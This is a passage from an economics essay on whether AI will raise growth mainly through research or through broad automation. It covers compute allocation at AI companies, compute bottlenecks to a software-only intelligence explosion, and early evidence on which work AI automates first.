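GATE leaves out most research, while Davidson and colleagues (2026) focus on it. In their model, research and automation in one field make research in other fields more productive, and higher output funds more research in every field. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedbacks together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

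Connections between fields can determine whether growth accelerates. Suppose two identical fields have β = 1, and each 1% advance in a field raises its own effective research input by 0.7%. Neither field can sustain an explosion alone, because 0.7 is less than 1. If each 1% advance also raises the other field's input by 0.4%, the total is 1.1, and growth in both fields accelerates.

Their simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, assumes full automation of software research and 5% automation of research in other fields. It reaches a singularity, where technology becomes infinite in the equations, within six years, despite so little automation outside software. The six years do not include the time needed to fully automate software research.

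Tasks that AI cannot yet do create bottlenecks in the model. These do not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough, since the remaining human tasks then shrink before they can stop progress. Whether an explosion occurs depends on the strength of the feedbacks, not on an optimal division of resources. As in the models with one field, constant research shares would change only the timing of an explosion. The model covers far more of research than GATE does but doesn't determine what share of an economy's resources should go to research, so the two complement each other.

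### How AI companies divide their compute

AI companies use compute in a way that GATE does not represent. They run experiments to find better methods, train the models that they release, and serve customers. Epoch AI found that final training runs take up only a small part of what companies spend on compute for research and development:

| Company | Research and development compute | Share for final training runs |
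|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $216 million or less | 12–23% |
| Z.ai | $216 million or less | 12–23% |

The two Chinese companies differ within those ranges. MiniMax spent $141 million, 22.6% of it on final training runs, and Z.ai spent $216 million, 12.3% of it on final runs. Shares of actual computation could differ from these shares of spending because some work uses chips more efficiently. Even so, most research compute evidently goes to work other than final runs, presumably mostly experiments. In GATE, software research requires money but no compute, so a planner who splits compute between training and inference never considers what may be the largest use of compute in research.

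Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. These figures do not separate spending on research from spending on serving customers.

Companies also have less freedom than the planner, who can reassign every chip each year. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developers may be unable to move this compute to research. The five largest developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran other systems, such as those that choose advertisements and posts on social media.

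Even with full control, a company would not choose the division that is best for society. Spillovers, duplication and creative destruction distort its research, as in any industry. For example, several companies may pay separately for models with nearly the same abilities, while GATE's planner pays once for the largest model, which everyone can use. A company with market power also charges more than the cost of the compute, so people use its model less than would be best, and too little compute goes to inference. A company may also need revenue from customers to pay for research, whereas the planner can draw on the whole world's output.

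Economists have yet to work out the best division among all these uses. Inference can be research when it runs automated researchers, so even GATE's pairing of training with research and inference with production does not always hold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, models only the inference compute that runs such researchers. It leaves the roles of training and experiments, and the choice among all three, to future research.

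## Will AI's economic value come mainly from research or from broad automation?

Broad automation will probably earn most of AI's revenue and add more to growth than research will over the next several years. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made the best-known case for this view in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), responding to the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who had all listed faster research among AI's greatest benefits. But AI has so far advanced faster in some kinds of research than in most ordinary jobs, the reverse of what Erdil and Barnett predicted.

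The debate mixes up three questions: which use of AI will earn the most revenue, which will add the most to growth, and which will come first. The answers can differ, since inventors capture only part of the value of their ideas, and the first jobs that AI takes over may make up a tiny part of the economy.

### What research has added to growth

Erdil and Barnett begin with growth accounting, which divides past growth among its sources. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that research by private firms added about 0.2 percentage points a year to US total factor productivity growth between 1988 and 2022. Public research makes up about a quarter of research spending, but economists credit it with a quarter of productivity growth, or another 0.2 points. All research together added about 0.4 points a year, which is half of total factor productivity growth but only a fifth of the 1.9%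 annual growth in labor productivity. Capital deepening (more machines and buildings per worker) accounted for about half of labor productivity growth. Much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

The United States invests about $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in private research. This ratio roughly matches their contributions to growth, since capital deepening added about five times as much as private research did.

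However, this kind of accounting understates research's contribution because it credits capital with the growth from machines that firms bought only because better technology had made them worthwhile. With a capital exponent of one third, attributing that growth to research raises its contribution from 0.4 to 0.6 points, or from a fifth of the total to nearly a third.

The estimate of 0.4 points may also be too low. With research at about 3% of GDP, it implies a social return of about 13%, less than the lowest estimate that Jones and Williams collected. Its match with research spending is weak evidence, because firms base their spending on their own profits and ignore spillovers. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that spillovers could explain low research spending, but they still doubt that formal research causes most productivity growth, since productivity varies between countries and periods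 for many other reasons. That doubt seems right, but it doesn't justify an estimate as low as 0.4 points.

### What one more researcher adds

Even if the accounting is correct, one more researcher could add a great deal. Research may have contributed little in the past because few people did it.

Erdil and Barnett put the labor elasticity of output at about 0.6, which means that 1% more labor raises output by 0.6%. They think the elasticity for research is about a fifth of that, or 0.12. But they note that the economy spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor, so 1% more labor costs about 20 times as much as 1% more research labor. A dollar spent on research therefore adds about four times as much output as a dollar spent on labor in general. They concede that the estimates of Bloom, Jones and their co-authors imply a research elasticity of about 0.3 if research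 causes all productivity growth. In that case, a dollar spent on research adds about ten times as much.

These ratios overstate the return to research, because its benefits arrive late and because part of its elasticity comes from equipment rather than researchers. The delay alone lowers them to about 2.5 and 4 if r − G is 5%, technology grows by 1% a year and λ = 1, but an extra dollar still produces more in research than in production.

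This advantage shrinks as AI workers move into research. Suppose that AI could do research and ordinary work equally well, and that the elasticities were the same at any scale. A perfectly patient planner would then divide AI labor in proportion to the elasticities. Research would get a sixth of AI labor if the research elasticity is 0.12, and a third if it is 0.3. Today, research gets about a twentieth of spending on human labor. The essay's numbers support its conclusion that most AI workers should do ordinary work, but they also imply that research should get a much larger share of AI labor than it gets of human labor.

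The revenue claim is the easiest to defend. Firms pay far more in wages for ordinary work than for research, and because of spillovers they will pay less for AI researchers than those researchers are worth to society. The use of AI for ordinary work is also spreading. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* describes a survey of 1,106 employed adults in which one in five American workers said that AI now does work they once gave to a coworker or contractor.

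### Research in the scenarios for 2030

In recent scenarios, too, almost all of AI's growth effect comes from ordinary work, at least until 2030. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) multiplies four numbers to approximate AI's effect on productivity: labor's share of income, the fraction of tasks that AI affects, how widely people use it on those tasks, and the gain from each use. In the middle scenario, the product is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3% by 2030. GDP rises by 8%, partly because automation also draws in capital. In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work, GDP is 32% higher than without AI, and growth reaches 15% a year.

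The model includes a small research channel. Research gets the same share of GDP as it would without AI, so when GDP is 32% higher, research input is 32% higher too. With λ/β at 0.35, this eventually raises the stock of ideas by about 10%. Most of that increase takes decades, and by 2030 the stock is only 0.6% higher.

Korinek and colleagues call this effect "likely a lower bound", with good reason. Their model assumes that AI helps research only as much as it helps the average industry, but AI companies' experience suggests that it helps some research far more. The model also assumes that new ideas don't speed up automation, so any acceleration from AI improving itself has to come through the assumed gain per task. This means some of the growth that the model attributes to ordinary work could come from AI research. The scenarios are therefore much better evidence about how slowly ideas raise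 output than about how much AI could speed up research.

Rapid progress in AI research would not guarantee rapid economic growth either. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and take 4 to 5% as their baseline. Erdil and Barnett, by contrast, expect broad automation eventually to make growth at least ten times faster, because a larger economy reinvests more.

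### Can AI research accelerate without more chips?

A software-only singularity would undermine the case for broad automation, because AI researchers could multiply by improving their own algorithms, without new chips. Erdil and Barnett consider such a singularity unlikely because AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need compute. If compute and research labor are gross complements, a shortage of compute eventually holds back progress, however many AI researchers there are. They knew of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor in AI research, so they used a value of 0.7 from a study of labor and capital in American manufacturing.

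The elasticity matters enormously. If compute and labor have equal weight in research and the stock of compute is fixed, an elasticity σ below one limits progress to 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) times its current pace:

| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed of AI software progress |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's |
| 0.7 | 5 times |
| 0.83 | about 30 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

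At 0.7, even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers could make progress only five times faster, and the pace would then fall as ideas got harder to find. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a reply from an organization that studies advanced AI, gives several reasons to think 0.7 is too low. Manufacturing studies typically cover only about a twofold change in the ratio of labor to capital, whereas AI could increase research labor many thousandfold. These studies also measure the effect of adding more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Finally, better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, so the number of experiments can grow even when compute is fixed.

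A skeptic can respond that only experiments close in size to the largest models count, and that better algorithms don't make those more numerous. Forethought points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithms kept improving. This is a strong answer to the claim that near-frontier experiments are indispensable. The note's preferred range for the elasticity, from 0.83 to 1, is less well supported because it rests mostly on judgments about what abundant AI researchers could do. The note gives only a 10 to 40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute by 100,000 within a year.

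Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from AI companies' choices. They used 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a period when compute became much cheaper relative to salaries. A larger shift from people to compute in response suggests that one can more easily replace the other.

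The baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. The estimate drops to −0.10 under the assumption that research requires experiments near the size of the largest models, so that each experiment uses more compute as models grow. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

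If the elasticity is above one, λ must exceed β for an explosion to occur, as usual. If it is below one, β must be negative. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible because a fixed staff of human researchers could then produce an explosion too.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, the ratio a news outlet had reported for OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this assumption makes the number of large experiments constant. The estimate then depends only on how the number of employees changed, so we can learn little from it about how companies trade off experiments against researchers.

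In a later Epoch AI essay, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Whitfill (2025) put λ/β between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, which is enough for an explosion if researchers are the only input. But if the elasticity is exactly one and compute has two thirds of the weight, the effective returns fall to a third of that, which is below one. They propose experiments to test such assumptions directly, for example by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets. Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, adds some support for a compute bottleneck in another Epoch AI essay, which reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and test.

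The same estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 can therefore support very different forecasts. If λ/β stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They consider the evidence mixed on whether compute would be a bottleneck, and limits on splitting research among many AI researchers could also slow progress.

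For now, the feedback from better AI to faster AI research seems too weak to sustain an acceleration. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that sustaining one would require each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from engineers suggest about 9% since coding agents appeared, and the figure has been rising. Cunningham and colleagues call this calculation rough, and warn that AI could become very good at improving its own algorithms without becoming equally good at other valuable work, so faster research might have little effect on the economy at first.

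### The odds for three feedback loops

Software is only one way in which AI could improve AI. It could also design better chips, or build more of them. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives rough odds that each of these loops would make progress accelerate after full automation:

| Feedback loop | Chance on its own | Chance together with the loops above |
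|---|---|---|
| Better software | 50% | n/a |
| Better chip designs | 65% | 75% |
| More chip production | 80% | 90% |

Each loop accelerates if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output. For software, the central estimate is that each doubling of inputs doubles output 1.2 times, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which is why the odds of acceleration are even. For chip design, the estimate is about 4 doublings. In chip production, robots build the factories, so twice as many robots can build at least twice as much, and any improvement in the robots favors acceleration. The combined odds are higher because the loops reinforce one another.

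These are judgments rather than measurements, and they leave out regulation and other human obstacles. They also concern only whether progress would speed up, not how fast it would be. The loop judged most promising automates physical work in factories, which is much closer to Erdil and Barnett's picture than to AI scientists in a data center. The chip-design loop supports the other side, because it is a form of research that could accelerate AI even if software alone could not. The essay doesn't consider that loop separately.

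### Which work is AI automating first?

Erdil and Barnett predicted that AI would take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it could fully take over research. They reviewed 14 tasks of medical scientists from O*NET, a survey of occupations, and judged that only six, such as writing journal articles and applying for grants, require abstract reasoning alone. Only one of the five most important tasks is among those six. The other four include handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. When they had GPT-4.5 label the tasks of 12 research occupations, it also classified much of the work as needing physical presence or complex computer use.

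But AI research doesn't require lab work such as handling tissue samples. Critics of the essay expect AI companies to automate it early, partly because AI researchers earn so much that replacing them would save money even if the AI were expensive to run. Failures also matter less in research, where one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones, than in surgery, where a surgeon has to be reliable every time. Regulators mostly leave AI research alone. Chan and colleagues add that success in AI research is often easy to measure and that AI companies have unmatched data on their own work.

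The critics also make an argument about national power rather than economic value. Competing governments might automate research on AI, chips and weapons first, even if automating ordinary work would add more to GDP.

In mathematics and AI research, the evidence up to late 2026 favors the critics. In November, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* (2026). Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed there with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. But people still do or closely supervise most of the work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers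 complete in hours or days.

Ordinary jobs have changed less. Korinek and colleagues describe the effects on the labor market so far as "relatively muted", with mixed evidence on starting wages in the occupations most exposed to AI. They note that the effects could stay small or could be the start of a much larger change.

Tests on real office work also reveal large gaps in AI's abilities. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would grade a colleague's. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel similarly observes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that AI can solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics but can't do the job of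 a video editor. He expects AI to become superb at AI research first, and expects that research to then produce more general abilities.

This doesn't refute the prediction about medical science, where laboratory work remains an obstacle. But "research" was too broad a category for predicting the order in which AI would automate work. Fields where a computer can test ideas quickly have moved ahead of most ordinary work, while fields that need laboratories may well come after it.

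Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, remains skeptical of a software-only singularity. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives it a 10 to 20% chance within three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gives it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which is considerably sooner than Erdil's forecast in an earlier interview with Patel that human-level AI was three decades away. Erdil expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
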